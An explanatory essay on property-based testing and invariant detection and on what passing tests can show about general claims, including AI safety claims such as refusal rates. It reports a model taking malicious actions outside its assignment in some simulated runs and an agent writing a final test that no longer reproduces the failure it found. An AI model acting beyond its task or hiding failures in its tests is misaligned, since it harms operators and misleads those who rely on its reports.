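# Property-based testing and invariant detection as grounds for general claims about neural network behaviour

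## What it means to claim more than was tested

Property-based testing and dynamic invariant detection are two software engineering methods for learning how a program behaves by running it. Both concern general rules, such as "the output list is always in order", but any run of a program covers only the inputs supplied. Software engineers have faced this gap for decades. Developers of AI models now face it too, because they publish general statements about a model's behaviour after testing a tiny share of what users could type.

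Suppose a developer sends 1,000 harmful requests to a language model, the model refuses all of them, and the developer writes "the model refuses harmful requests". This is a behavioural claim, meaning a statement about what a system does over some set of inputs, but it doesn't specify the set. Linguists call sentences of this form generics. The encyclopedia entry *Generic Generalizations* explains that "ravens are black" carries no information about how many ravens are black. Similarly, the developer's sentence could be a report on the 1,000 requests tested, a distributional claim about how often the model refuses requests drawn from some distribution, or a universal claim that it refuses every harmful request. Each of these needs very different evidence.

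As a report on the sample, "the model refuses harmful requests" means that this version of the model refused these 1,000 requests on the day of the test. To support that report, the developer needs only the requests, the replies and the rule for deciding what counts as a refusal. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) proposes a checklist for research papers that separates claims about how a model behaved at one specific time from generalizable claims, which expect the behaviour to recur or credit the model with a trait or capacity. By that standard, hardly anyone would read "the model refuses harmful requests" as only a report on the sample. Researchers also go beyond what they tested when they measure ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that they mostly treat a score on a fixed set of questions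 as if it were the capability itself.

A distributional claim sets an upper limit on the failure rate for requests drawn from a particular source with particular probabilities, for example that the model complies with at most three in 1,000. The evidence for it is a set of independent random draws from that same source. If the model refuses 1,000 such requests in a row, the failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. At a million such requests a day, that still allows for some 3,000 failures daily. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a clean test sample sets no upper limit on the failure rate under a different distribution unless some further assumption links the two. All the failures could involve requests that the test almost never samples but users send constantly.

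A universal claim is a claim that there are no failures anywhere in a stated set, for example that a model refuses every harmful request anyone could type. If the model complies with even one such request, the claim is false. Test refusals are enough to establish the claim only if the tests cover the whole set. Otherwise, the developer also needs either a proof that covers the untested requests or a defensible assumption that the model responds to them as it did to the tested ones.

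The developer's reasoning has some support. Schiller argues in *Genericity and Inductive Inference* that confirming instances support belief in a generic, not in a universal generalisation, and that such inferences are typically correct. That may well be right, but it helps less with safety claims than with claims about ravens. A generic can be true despite exceptions and doesn't specify how many there are. With a safety claim, people worry about the exceptions, since anyone who wants harmful help will look for them.

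The documents that developers publish with new models contain real examples of this case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, also gives results for earlier models, including Claude Opus 5, which responded harmlessly to 100% of single-message harmful requests about child safety. In longer conversations on the same subject with a simulated user, it behaved appropriately throughout in only 86%. The two tests use different grading, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but nobody could have inferred the second from the first. Results also vary with the standing instructions a model receives. Across all harmful single-message requests, Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% with no such instructions and 99.53% with those used on Anthropic's consumer site. In its prose about child abuse, Anthropic writes that the model "reliably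 refused clearly adversarial requests", which is another generic claim.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more guarded. OpenAI gave the model very hard hacking exercises and planted other servers nearby that it could attack to cheat. Astra never attacked them, but OpenAI says that a zero rate in this test does not establish that the model would respect every boundary in real settings. Another test in the same document supports that caution. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a different simulation in which internet access seemed to be on by accident, and Astra took malicious actions outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 in 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it is also uncertain how far those failures carry over to real networks.

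### Properties and the parts of a test

Testing a claim requires stating it precisely, usually as a property of the form *for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))*. Here *x* is an input, *f* is the system and *f(x)* is its output. *P* specifies which inputs the property covers, and *Q* is the condition the output must meet. *A Generalised Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) uses this form for properties of neural networks, and the form fits ordinary programs equally well.

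Softmax is a small program that turns a list of numbers into a list of probabilities:

softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

Its input space, the set of all inputs it could receive, contains every list of numbers that the computer can store. Let *P* be "every number in the list is finite" and let *Q* be "the outputs add up to 1, within rounding". *Falsify your Software* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2020) tests the obvious implementation in two ways. A hand-written test supplies the list 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, and the program passes. The other test uses a generator, which is code or a model that produces test inputs, to produce lists and tables of finite numbers. An oracle is whatever decides whether an output satisfies the property, and here it is a line of code that adds up the outputs and compares the total with 1.

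The generated test fails almost instantly and returns a counterexample, a list containing only the number 710. The exponential of 710 is too large for the computer's number format and overflows to infinity, and infinity divided by infinity is not a number. Hatfield-Dodds describes the evidence from hand-picked examples as anecdotal, and here it wrongly suggested that the property held.

Whether a test finds the 710 depends on its sampling distribution, the probabilities with which it picks its inputs. Claessen and Hughes (2000), in *QuickCheck*, call it meaningless to talk about random testing without discussing that distribution. One generator in their paper draws whole numbers between −20 and 20. A softmax test that used it on lists of ordinary length would pass however long it ran, even though the property is false.

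The oracle also limits the result, because a passing run supports only the property that the oracle checked, which can be much weaker than the one the tester had in mind. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, give the example of a sorting program with an oracle that checks only whether the output is in order. A program that silently drops elements passes. To catch it, the oracle must compare the output with the input, so that *Q* becomes a condition on both.

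### The same test on a language model

A neural network is also a function *f*, but nobody writes out its rules. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed simple function to the total. The output is the neuron's activation for that input. During training, an algorithm sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time so that the network's outputs on example data move closer to the desired ones.

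Some networks have only a few inputs, each with a clear meaning, which makes properties easy to state. The networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, take a handful of sensor measurements and score five possible pieces of advice, among them "weak left" and "clear of conflict". For example, one property is that if the distance to the other aircraft is dangerously small, the advice is not "clear of conflict". Flinkow and colleagues note that neural networks often fail to satisfy the properties people want after ordinary training, which is why they build such properties into training.

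A language model is a neural network that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its input, the prompt, is a sequence of tokens. The input space is therefore finite, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts alone. Most are gibberish, but the meaningful ones are still far too many to test one by one.

To produce a reply, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The system usually draws the next token at random from those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal on one try and a compliant answer on the next. *f(x)* is then no longer a single output, and even for one fixed *x*, "the model refuses *x*" could mean either that every possible reply is a refusal or that a reply is a refusal with high probability.

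Published figures do not always show what share of a model's responses are bad. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The published numbers therefore give the share of prompts that produced at least one bad response, but not the share of responses that were bad, which is closer to what users encounter.

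The other parts of the test also get vaguer. A computer can check *P* for softmax, but for the refusal claim *P* is "this prompt asks for help with something harmful", which somebody has to judge. The generator may be a hand-written list, a set of templates or another language model. For its longer conversations, Anthropic has policy experts describe a simulated user's persona, aims and tactics, and an older Claude model then writes that user's messages. The sampling distribution results from those choices, and no one can write it down as they could for the numbers from −20 to 20.

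The oracle is often a language model too. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) prints its judge's instructions, which count a reply as a refusal if it clearly declines and provides no substantive requested content. A reply that refuses but then supplies useful content does not count, and neither does garbled text, unless it clearly refuses. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose but then described how to make the injection safer. A search for phrases like "I can't help" would probably score that as a refusal, while Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flagged many responses of this kind.

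Small differences in the oracle can change which claim the results support. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports results for 50 harmful requests put directly to the model GPT-6-Luna, averaged over three runs. Only 2.7% of the attempts got harmful help, but the model explicitly refused only 46.0%. At least half of the replies were therefore neither refusals nor successful attacks. These numbers fit the claim that the model rarely gives harmful help, but not the claim that it refuses harmful requests.

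### From a rule to runs, and from runs to a rule

In property-based testing, a person, or lately a language model, states a property that the program should satisfy and supplies a generator to produce inputs and an oracle to check the results. A tool such as QuickCheck, which made the approach popular, then runs the program on many generated inputs and looks for one that violates the property. A single violation disproves the claim that the property holds for all inputs. If the tool finds no violation, the property has held on the inputs tried, and how strongly this supports the general claim depends on how likely those inputs were to expose a failure.

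Dynamic invariant detection works in the opposite direction, from runs to rules. A tool such as Daikon records the values of a program's variables while the program runs, checks them against candidate rules ("this number is never negative", "these two lists have the same length") and discards every candidate that some run violates. It reports the rest as likely invariants, which are properties that held in every observed run and are guesses about all runs. Suppose such a tool monitored the faulty softmax program on lists of small numbers, and its candidates included rules about sums. It would report that the outputs always add up to 1, which is false at 710. It might also report that no input exceeds 4, which describes the test lists rather than softmax.

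Invariant detection can infer a rule from observed runs, and property-based testing can then search for counterexamples. But a rule inferred from 1,000 runs and not violated in 1,000 more is still supported by only 2,000 runs. With ordinary programs, engineers regularly trust such rules on inputs that nobody has tried, and they are often right to. Can either method, or the two combined, justify the same trust in a claim about a neural network?

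## How property-based testing works and what a passing run shows

Sorting is a convenient example of a property-based test because the right answer is easy to recognise. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a small sorting program with a planted bug. The program uses quicksort, which takes the first number as a pivot, puts smaller numbers before it and larger ones after it, and sorts each group the same way. The faulty version keeps only numbers strictly smaller or larger than the pivot, so it drops any second copy of the pivot and turns [5, 2, 5] into [2, 5].

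### One run, step by step

The tester first writes the property. For sorting, the output must be in ascending order and contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

Few properties determine the right answer this completely, and testers often use weaker ones. A round-trip property requires that encoding a text and then decoding it returns the original. A metamorphic relation is a property that links the outputs for two or more related inputs. For example, a tester can check that sin(π − x) = sin(x) without knowing the correct value of either sine.

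The property itself can be wrong. Hatfield-Dodds suggests, as a metamorphic relation for softmax, that multiplying all the inputs by a constant should leave the outputs roughly unchanged. This is false, since doubling the inputs from (0, 1) to (0, 2) changes the outputs from about (0.27, 0.73) to about (0.12, 0.88). Adding a constant to all the inputs does leave the outputs unchanged, and Hatfield-Dodds's fix for the overflow at 710 relies on this by subtracting the largest input from all of them. A correct program would fail a test of the multiplication rule, so someone has to look at each counterexample and decide whether the program or the property is wrong.

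Next, the tester writes the generator, which has to respect the precondition, the *P* in "*P(x)* implies *Q(f(x))*". Quicksort accepts any list of numbers, but binary search, which finds a number by repeatedly halving a list, works only if the list is already in order. A tester could generate random lists and throw away the unordered ones, but ten different numbers in random order are ascending only about once in 3.6 million tries. It is much better to build valid inputs directly, in this case by sorting each list. The manual for Hypothesis, the most popular Python library for property-based testing, gives a similar example for pairs in which the first number must not exceed the second. The generator draws the first number freely, then uses it as the minimum for the second.

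Discarding inputs also limits what a passing run can show. Naziri and colleagues describe a PostgreSQL database test that discards every generated query the server rejects. However long that test runs, it can't detect a server that wrongly rejects valid queries.

The tool then draws inputs (100 by default in Hypothesis), runs the program on each and applies the oracle. Suppose it draws [5, −3, 12, 5, 0]. The program returns [−3, 0, 5, 12], which is in order but has lost a 5, so the oracle rejects it. This is already a counterexample, but in a list of 40 numbers the cause would be hard to spot. The tool therefore shrinks the input. It tries simpler variants, keeps a variant if the test still fails on it, and otherwise goes back to the last one that failed. One possible sequence is:

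| List tried | Program's output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| [5, −3, 12, 5, 0] | [−3, 0, 5, 12] | fails (the original counterexample) |
| [5, −3, 12, 5] | [−3, 5, 12] | fails, keep |
| [5, −3, 5] | [−3, 5] | fails, keep |
| [5, 5] | [5] | fails, keep |
| [5] | [5] | passes, go back to [5, 5] |
| [0, 5] | [0, 5] | passes, go back to [5, 5] |
| [0, 0] | [0] | fails, and nothing simpler does |

The minimal counterexample, [0, 0], suggests that repeated numbers trigger the failure. Shrunk inputs must also meet the precondition, or lowering the second number of an ordered pair could produce an invalid pair and a false alarm. Hypothesis avoids this by enforcing the generator's rules during shrinking.

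The simplest failing input isn't necessarily typical or serious. If a test tolerates errors of up to one unit, the tool may reduce an input that causes a huge error to one whose error is barely above the limit. A minimal example therefore doesn't show whether the bug is subtle or very serious, which Hatfield-Dodds calls the "threshold problem".

### Why generators favour edge cases

Claessen and Hughes introduced property-based testing in 2000 with QuickCheck, a Haskell library that left the distribution of inputs to the tester. David MacIver released Hypothesis in early 2015, and in *In praise of property-based testing* (Increment, 2019) he describes working to bring the method into the mainstream. In Hypothesis, by contrast with QuickCheck, the user chooses which inputs are possible and the library chooses how likely each one is, partly because its developers think people are bad at choosing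 distributions that find bugs. According to the documentation page *Domain and distribution*, the developers tune the default distribution to find bugs in as few runs as possible, and it is neither uniform nor realistic.

Hypothesis draws troublesome values far more often than a uniform draw would. Since January 2026 it has generated powers of 2 more often, according to its *Changelog*, and it also keeps a stock of special strings. This works because programmers' mistakes cluster at the edges of the input space, such as zero, an empty list or the largest number a format can hold. In an older Hypothesis manual, a round-trip test of an encoder immediately fails on the empty string. Hatfield-Dodds recalls a user whose code for transforming coordinates failed only on singular matrices, which are grids of numbers that have no inverse. A draw from a continuous uniform distribution would hit one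 with probability zero, but Hypothesis promptly generated one, although it has no built-in knowledge of matrices.

No single input distribution suits every bug. If a generator fills ten-number lists uniformly from all 32-bit integers, only about one list in 95 million contains a repeated number, so the faulty quicksort will almost certainly pass. The range from −20 to 20 misses the softmax failure, but about 70% of ten-integer lists drawn uniformly from it contain a repeat, so the test finds the sorting bug at once.

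Because of the same bias, testers can't infer a failure rate from the results. Suppose a function fails only on zero, and the library draws zero in one test out of 20, so 5% of the tests fail. If inputs were drawn uniformly from the 32-bit integers, the function would fail about once in 4.3 billion calls. In an online shop where zero stands for an empty basket, it could fail on a third of all calls. The 5% measures only how often the generator produced zero. A tester can't easily correct for this, because the distribution of generated inputs depends on both the generator's description and the code under test. Hypothesis also saves failing inputs and replays them in later runs, so the inputs are not independent draws. A clean run therefore gives no statistical limit on the failure rate in real use.

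### What a pass leaves open

Suppose a function should return any 32-bit integer unchanged, and does so for every input except 7919, for which it returns 0. There are 2³² possible inputs, so a uniform draw hits the bug with probability 2⁻³². About one in 43 million runs of 100 draws would find it, and a tester would need roughly 3 billion draws for an even chance of doing so.

A correct function is certain to pass 100 draws, and this faulty one passes with a probability of about 0.99999998. A pass therefore gives the tester almost no reason to believe that the function is correct rather than faulty at 7919. By contrast, a bug that affects one input in ten would survive 100 independent draws only about three times in 100,000, so a pass is strong evidence against it. The strength of the evidence against a bug depends on how often the generator produces inputs that trigger it.

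Favouring edge cases doesn't help much with 7919, which is neither a power of 2 nor close to any boundary. Recent versions of Hypothesis also collect constants from the program's source code and sometimes try them as inputs, so they may well find the bug if the code contains the condition "x == 7919". But if the programmer wrote the same condition as "x + 81 == 8000", the tool collects 81 and 8000, neither of which triggers the bug.

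At a million tests per second, the tester could try all 4.3 billion inputs to this function in about 72 minutes, and a pass would prove that the property holds for every input. Doing the same for a function of two 32-bit integers would take about 585,000 years, so testers have to sample inputs for most programs.

### How good the tests are at finding bugs

Several studies have measured how many bugs property-based tests find in software, but none of them measured how often a property that passes its tests is true. Supporting a general claim would require that measurement.

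Mutation testing is a common way to measure bug finding. Researchers insert small faults, called mutants, into a working program and count how many of them make a test fail. Another measure is code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests execute. *Etna* (2026), which presents a platform for comparing generators, prefers mutation testing because higher coverage does not always mean better bug finding. For example, the list [5, 2, 9] executes every line of the faulty quicksort without exposing the fault.

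In *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, Ravi and Coblenz (2025) applied mutation testing to the test suites of 40 projects. The average property-based test found about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test, which typically checks a few hand-picked examples. This ratio compares single tests and doesn't adjust for computing time or programmers' effort.

Two other results from Ravi and Coblenz show why bug finding is an unreliable guide to how far a pass can be trusted. Tests that look for exceptions, check types or check that an item is in a collection were over 19 times more effective at finding mutants than other kinds of property-based test. Some of these properties are very weak. A test that only checks whether a function returns a number may catch many mutants, but a pass supports only the claim that it does return one. They also found that 76% of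 the mutants they detected were caught within the first 20 inputs. Discoveries could slow after that because few bugs remain, or because the remaining bugs are hard for the generator to reach.

A much smaller experiment found no overall advantage for property-based tests. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) had a Claude model write property-based and example-based tests for 16 short programs with known bugs. Each kind of test caught 11 of the bugs, but together they caught 13, because each passed two faulty programs that the other caught. Sixteen programs are too few to settle which kind is better.

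Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, searched 100 popular Python packages for unknown bugs. Their agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, read the code and documentation, proposed properties, wrote and ran Hypothesis tests, and filed a report when it judged a failure to be a real bug. It produced 984 reports at $5.56 each. The researchers reviewed 50 and judged 28 valid (56%, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 70%). They drew those 50 from the 80% of reports that a model scored highest, so the valid share among all 984 may well be lower. Of the 21 reports with a top score on a later grading scheme, 18 were valid.

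One valid report concerned NumPy, Python's main numerical library. Its function for sampling from the Wald distribution, which has no negative values, sometimes returned negative numbers because of rounding errors, and the maintainers merged a fix. Another report was about a function for calculating the date of Easter that sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. That function's maintainers replied that this was intended and came from differing calendar systems, so the property was wrong.

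Nobody knows how many bugs those 100 packages contain, so we can't tell from the study how many the agent missed. PBT-Bench makes it possible to count missed bugs, because Jing and colleagues planted 365 known bugs in 40 Python libraries. They designed the bugs so that generic random inputs almost never trigger them. To find one, a tester has to work out from the documentation which unusual inputs matter and write a generator that produces them. Eight language models released between November 2025 and April 2026 found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the bugs when instructed to write property-based tests. Claude Opus 4.8, added later, found 81.2%.

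The misses are more informative about what a pass is worth. In a sample of misses under those instructions, the generator caused 62%. In half of these, the model had set Hypothesis to discard exactly the inputs that trigger the bug. In the other half, the range of generated values didn't include them. Running such a test for longer would not help, because it can never try those inputs.

The miss rates don't carry over to ordinary software, since Jing and colleagues selected difficult bugs and dropped or redesigned problems that two reference models had solved completely. Even with a miss rate that did carry over, estimating how likely a passing program is to be correct would require knowing how common bugs were before testing. Suppose a test catches 80% of faulty programs and never fails a correct one. If half of all programs are faulty, about one in six of those that pass is faulty. If only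 one program in 100 is faulty, the figure is about one in 500.

Naziri and colleagues applied the agent from the Python study to ten programs, including databases, compilers and software that runs language models. They sent 180 bug reports to the maintainers, who have so far confirmed 109 and rejected 3. Of the confirmed bugs, 65 were new and other people had independently reported the remaining 44. Filtering accounts for much of the low rejection rate, because a model discarded apparent false alarms and the researchers read every candidate before sending it. In a separate sample of 30 unfiltered test failures, only 9 were real bugs. Most of the reported bugs were wrong results, which only an oracle can detect, while 24 were crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs.

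The researchers also compared the agent's tests with fuzzers, tools that feed a program large numbers of generated inputs, mostly to find crashes. In 12-hour runs on the same two compilers, the fuzzer MetaMut found 23 crashes and the fuzzer GrayC found 4. The agent's tests, which were not designed to find crashes, found 4, none of which the fuzzers found.

In one case, the agent reported that ifftshift, a function in the neural network library PyTorch, failed when called with no dimensions to rearrange. It then wrote a final test that no longer generates such calls, so anyone who reran only that test would not see the failure.

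## How invariant detection works and how often it is wrong

A property-based test can only check a property that somebody has already thought of, whereas dynamic invariant detection generates candidate properties automatically. *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) describes an early version of Daikon, the best-known tool for this.

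### From runs to candidate rules

Take a function that receives a list and a number n, adds up the first n elements and returns the total. Daikon first instruments the function, which means inserting code that writes the variables' values to a file each time the function starts or returns. The user then runs it on some test inputs, for example these:

| Run | List | n | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [4, 1, 7] | 3 | 12 |
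| 2 | [2, −6, 9, 3] | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | [−5, 1, 0, 2, −1] | 5 | −3 |

Daikon adds some quantities that the program never stores, such as each list's length, sum, smallest element and largest element. It then fills in a fixed set of templates with every suitable variable, pair or triple of variables. The templates include "x is constant", "x lies between a and b", "x is less than y" and "y = ax + b". By 2007 there were 75 of them, according to Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007), in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*. Daikon checks every candidate against the recorded runs and deletes it at the first violation:

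| Candidate at the function's exit | Template | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the list is in ascending order | element order | run 1 violates it |
| total = 12 | constant | run 2 violates it |
| total > n | ordering | run 3 violates it |
| total = 24 − 4n | linear relation | fits runs 1 and 2, but run 3 violates it |
| total = sum of the list | equality | survives |
| n = length of the list | equality | survives |
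| n lies between 3 and 5 | range | survives |

The range describes only the three test lists and is false as a general rule, because the function works on lists of any length. The rule about the sum describes the function's purpose, but it is guaranteed to hold only when n is the length of the list, as it was in every test. If a caller passes n = 2 with a list of three elements, the function correctly adds the first two, and the total may not equal the sum of the whole list.

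Ernst and colleagues ran a textbook function that sums a list on 100 random lists of 7 to 13 elements, with values from −100 to 100. Daikon reported that the total equals the sum, which is the textbook's specification, and that n equals the length of the list, a condition the textbook had left out. But it also reported that n lies between 7 and 13 and that no element is below −100. These last two rules disappeared when they used 100 lists with the same average length and values but drawn from exponential distributions.

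### The test for coincidence

After only a few runs, many candidates survive by luck, so Daikon's last step suppresses those that could easily be coincidences. Suppose a variable x takes values in a range of r whole numbers that includes 0, but none of the s recorded samples is 0. If all r values are equally likely and the samples are independent, the probability of this happening by chance is

(1 − 1/r)ˢ

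Daikon reports the rule "x is never 0" only if this probability is below a chosen threshold. For r = 100 and a threshold of 1%, 0.99ˢ must be less than 0.01. This gives s > ln 0.01 / ln 0.99 ≈ 458.2, so Daikon needs at least 459 samples.

Real programs rarely produce every value equally often. Suppose x is the number of seats left on a flight, from 0 to 99, and it is zero in only one call out of 10,000. A set of 459 independent samples has a 95.5% chance of containing no zero, in which case Daikon would report the false rule that x is never zero. A stricter threshold of one in a million raises the requirement to 1,375 samples, which would still miss the zero 87% of the time. A tester would need about 46,000 samples for a 99% chance of seeing at least one zero.

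Ernst and colleagues use the threshold only to decide which rules are worth showing to a programmer. It is not the probability that a reported rule is false, and they warn against treating it as confidence that the rule holds for all inputs. They set it at 1% for their demonstration but recommend a much smaller value in practice, because a tool that checks millions of candidate rules could otherwise report thousands of coincidences.

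The samples may not be independent either. The summing function passes the top of its loop about 11 times per list, and the early Daikon counted every pass as a new sample, even though the list hadn't changed. It therefore reported an upper limit on the list's elements at the top of the loop but not at the function's entry or exit, where it had only 100 samples. The researchers later changed it to count a value again only after the program sets it again.

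A bigger problem is that many false rules come from how the test inputs were generated rather than from coincidence. Daikon accepts a range limit if, for example, values occur about equally often up to the limit and then stop. The lengths from 7 to 13 fit that pattern because the researchers' generator never produced any others. More tests from the same generator only strengthen the wrong conclusion. The first 100 lists supported only the lower limit of −100 on the elements, but with larger sets Daikon always reported both −100 and 100.

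For the same reason, it isn't very reassuring that Daikon's output changes less as tests accumulate. Ernst and colleagues tried it on replace, a 563-line program for substituting text, using random selections from a pool of 5,542 test cases. Only 2.5% of the two-variable rules differed between 2,000 and 2,500 cases. They suggest that the output might be approaching the program's true set of invariants, but it could equally be approaching the set of rules that hold on that pool.

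### How many reported rules are false

Estimates of Daikon's error rate vary widely. Ernst, Perkins and colleagues report that an automatic checker could prove over 95% of its rules in experiments with Java programs. In *Are My Invariants Valid?*, Hellendoorn, Polozov and colleagues (2019) inspected by hand nearly 500 Daikon rules for 35 methods (functions belonging to a class) in seven large C# projects. The raters judged 31.7% of the rules valid, 42.6% false and 25.7% irrelevant to the method. Of the relevant rules, 57% were false.

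One of the false rules concerned a method that adds a number to a counter. The tests called the method only once on each counter, so Daikon reported that the counter is always zero before the call and always equals the number added after it.

Program size probably explains much of the gap. The early experiments that paired Daikon with a checker used small programs, many from textbooks. A modest set of tests can exercise such programs quite thoroughly. Hellendoorn and colleagues argue that a large program's state is far too complex to capture by running the program, however well its developers test it.

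A rule that is false in general can still be useful, because it accurately describes the tests. For a program that stores a stack of objects, Daikon reported that no element is ever null (Java's marker for "no object"). The program allows nulls, but the tests never included one, so the rule showed that a test was missing.

Two programmers expected one variable in the replace program to be strictly smaller than another whenever a certain function started, but Daikon's rule allowed the variables to be equal. When the programmers looked up the runs in which they were equal, they found that the program could overrun an array, a bug that had apparently gone unnoticed despite the 5,542 test cases.

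### Letting a language model propose the rules

*Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026) replaces the templates with a language model. Its detector, Oca, gives gpt-4.1-mini a Java method's source code and information about the surrounding class, and asks for up to five rules at each entry and exit. Oca discards obvious tautologies and rules that don't compile, inserts the rest into the program as checks, and runs the project's existing tests. It reports every rule that the tests evaluated at least once and never violated.

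These rules can call any of the program's own methods, which Daikon's templates can't do. One method in Spring, a Java framework, converts a collection into an object of another type, but returns the collection unchanged if its type already fits. Oca reported exactly that rule, while Daikon reported only that the method doesn't change one internal field. On average, 28% of the rules Oca reported call a method specific to the project.

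Because of this freedom, evaluating a rule may alter the program's data or never finish. Oca checks for stalled runs and for tests that newly fail, and disables the rules that cause them. A side effect that no test detects can still distort the results.

Arvan and colleagues sampled 50 rules from each tool, covering 19 methods in six Java projects, to find out how many reported rules hold in general. One author rewrote Daikon's rules as Java expressions so that the notation wouldn't reveal their origin. Two others then judged from the source code whether each rule followed from the program's logic and its programmers' intent. They agreed on 89 of the 100 rules, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.78, and a third settled the disagreements. In the final classification, 38 of Daikon's 50 rules (76%) and 9 of Oca's 50 (18%) were false in general.

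The individual percentages are rough, with 95% intervals of about 63% to 86% for Daikon and 10% to 31% for Oca even if the 50 rules were independent draws, and rules about the same method are not independent. The comparison also somewhat favours Oca, because the researchers chose its prompt using the same six projects, and on three of them Daikon could process only a sample of the recorded executions, which leaves some false rules in its output. Still, only a very large distortion would close the gap of 58 percentage points.

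Across 11 projects, Oca also took less time than Daikon (566 minutes against 2,817) and used less disk space (27 GB against 827 GB), though it required about $55 in language model fees.

The researchers then asked whether the rules could expose real bugs when used as properties for property-based testing. They took 25 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs with a faulty and a fixed version of each program. For each bug, they:

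1. ran the faulty version on its tests, leaving out those that reveal the bug, and kept the rules that held;
2. ran the bug-revealing tests and noted which rules they violated;
3. checked that the fixed version's full test suite never violated those same rules.

Oca's rules exposed 9 of the 25 bugs and Daikon's exposed 4. Five of Oca's nine came from one project, Collections, where Daikon's rules exposed one. Of the other 20 bugs, Oca's rules exposed 4 and Daikon's exposed 3, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that Oca's advantage would carry over to other projects.

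One bug that both tools exposed was in a method that computes a sum of squared errors, which can't be negative. Both tools had inferred that the result is at least 0. On the bug-revealing input, rounding errors made the result about −7.1 × 10⁻¹⁵, which violated that invariant.

Defects4J supplied the bug-revealing inputs, so neither tool had to generate them. The experiment therefore measures whether a rule recognises a failure when given the right input. A random generator might take a very long time to find data whose rounding errors give a negative sum. Generators also caused most of the sampled misses in PBT-Bench, so 9 out of 25 is probably well above what these rules would achieve with generated inputs. The third step removes false alarms by using the fixed version, which a developer looking for an unknown bug wouldn't have.

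Daikon often misses bugs even with this help. In *SemLoc* (2026), Daikon inferred an average of 78 rules per program from the passing tests of 809 faulty programs. In 451 of the programs, no failing test violated any of the rules.

### What the lower error rate owes to the source code

Oca's advantage must come mainly from which rules the tools propose, and Oca's model reads the program before proposing any. Oca's testing is no stricter than Daikon's. Both tools used the projects' existing tests, but Daikon also checks whether a rule could have held by chance, while Oca can report a rule after a single evaluation.

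Hellendoorn and colleagues provide more direct evidence that reading the code helps. They trained a neural network to predict whether an inferred rule is valid, and compared a version that saw the method's code with one that saw only the rule. They scored each version by how well it ranked valid rules above invalid ones, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. On the rules that people had judged, the network scored 83.0% with the code and 60.9% without it.

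The training labels came from an automatic check that marked a rule valid if no test contradicted it. When the researchers also used those labels for scoring, the versions with and without the code were at most about three points apart. Including the code made a large difference only when they scored whether a rule was actually true. In one example, Daikon inferred that a variable is never null, but the method begins by checking whether it is null. A programmer writes such a check because a null might occur, even if no test produced one.

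When Arvan and colleagues added observed inputs and outputs to Oca's prompt, the model sometimes based its rules on features of those examples, such as numeric ranges, which is the kind of mistake Daikon makes. In the methods they inspected by hand, information about the surrounding class more often led to rules about what the method does.

However, Oca always had the method's source code in this comparison, so nobody knows how much of the drop from 76% to 18% is due to reading it. Oca is also far more selective. On the six projects it reported 20,518 rules, while Daikon reported 498,100, many of them about variables that have little to do with each other. The language model's training data may also have included these popular open-source projects.

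Source code helps because it contains information about inputs that the tests don't cover. Variable names, comments and checks for special cases indicate what the programmer expected. A neural network's weights include none of these, so a detector that observes a network's runs has information more like Daikon's than Oca's.

### Attacking or proving the surviving rules

Property-based testing can check the rules that a detector has inferred by generating inputs that might violate them. If a counterexample shows that a rule is wrong, the tester can correct the rule and test it again. The tester can also replace the input generator with a prover, which tries to show that no input violates the rule.

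*Code-Augur* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) uses such a loop to look for security flaws. Whenever its language-model agent judges a piece of code to be safe, the agent must add the assumption behind that judgement to the program as a check. A fuzzer then searches for inputs that violate the check. Luo and colleagues use a fuzzer for this search because the agent would tend to overlook the same cases it missed when writing the check.

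The main example is a library for converting colours between formats. From a check on the formats, the agent concludes that both sides of a conversion always have the same number of colour channels. But the check lets a wildcard format through, so a crafted file can declare 13 channels where there should be one, and the program may then read past the end of a 4-byte buffer. The mismatch arises well before any visible error, which makes it easier for a fuzzer to find a violation of the rule than a crash.

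The system found 22 new vulnerabilities in open-source projects, and developers have fixed or confirmed 16 of them. This shows that trying to break inferred rules is a good way to find bugs, but it doesn't show how many of the surviving rules are true.

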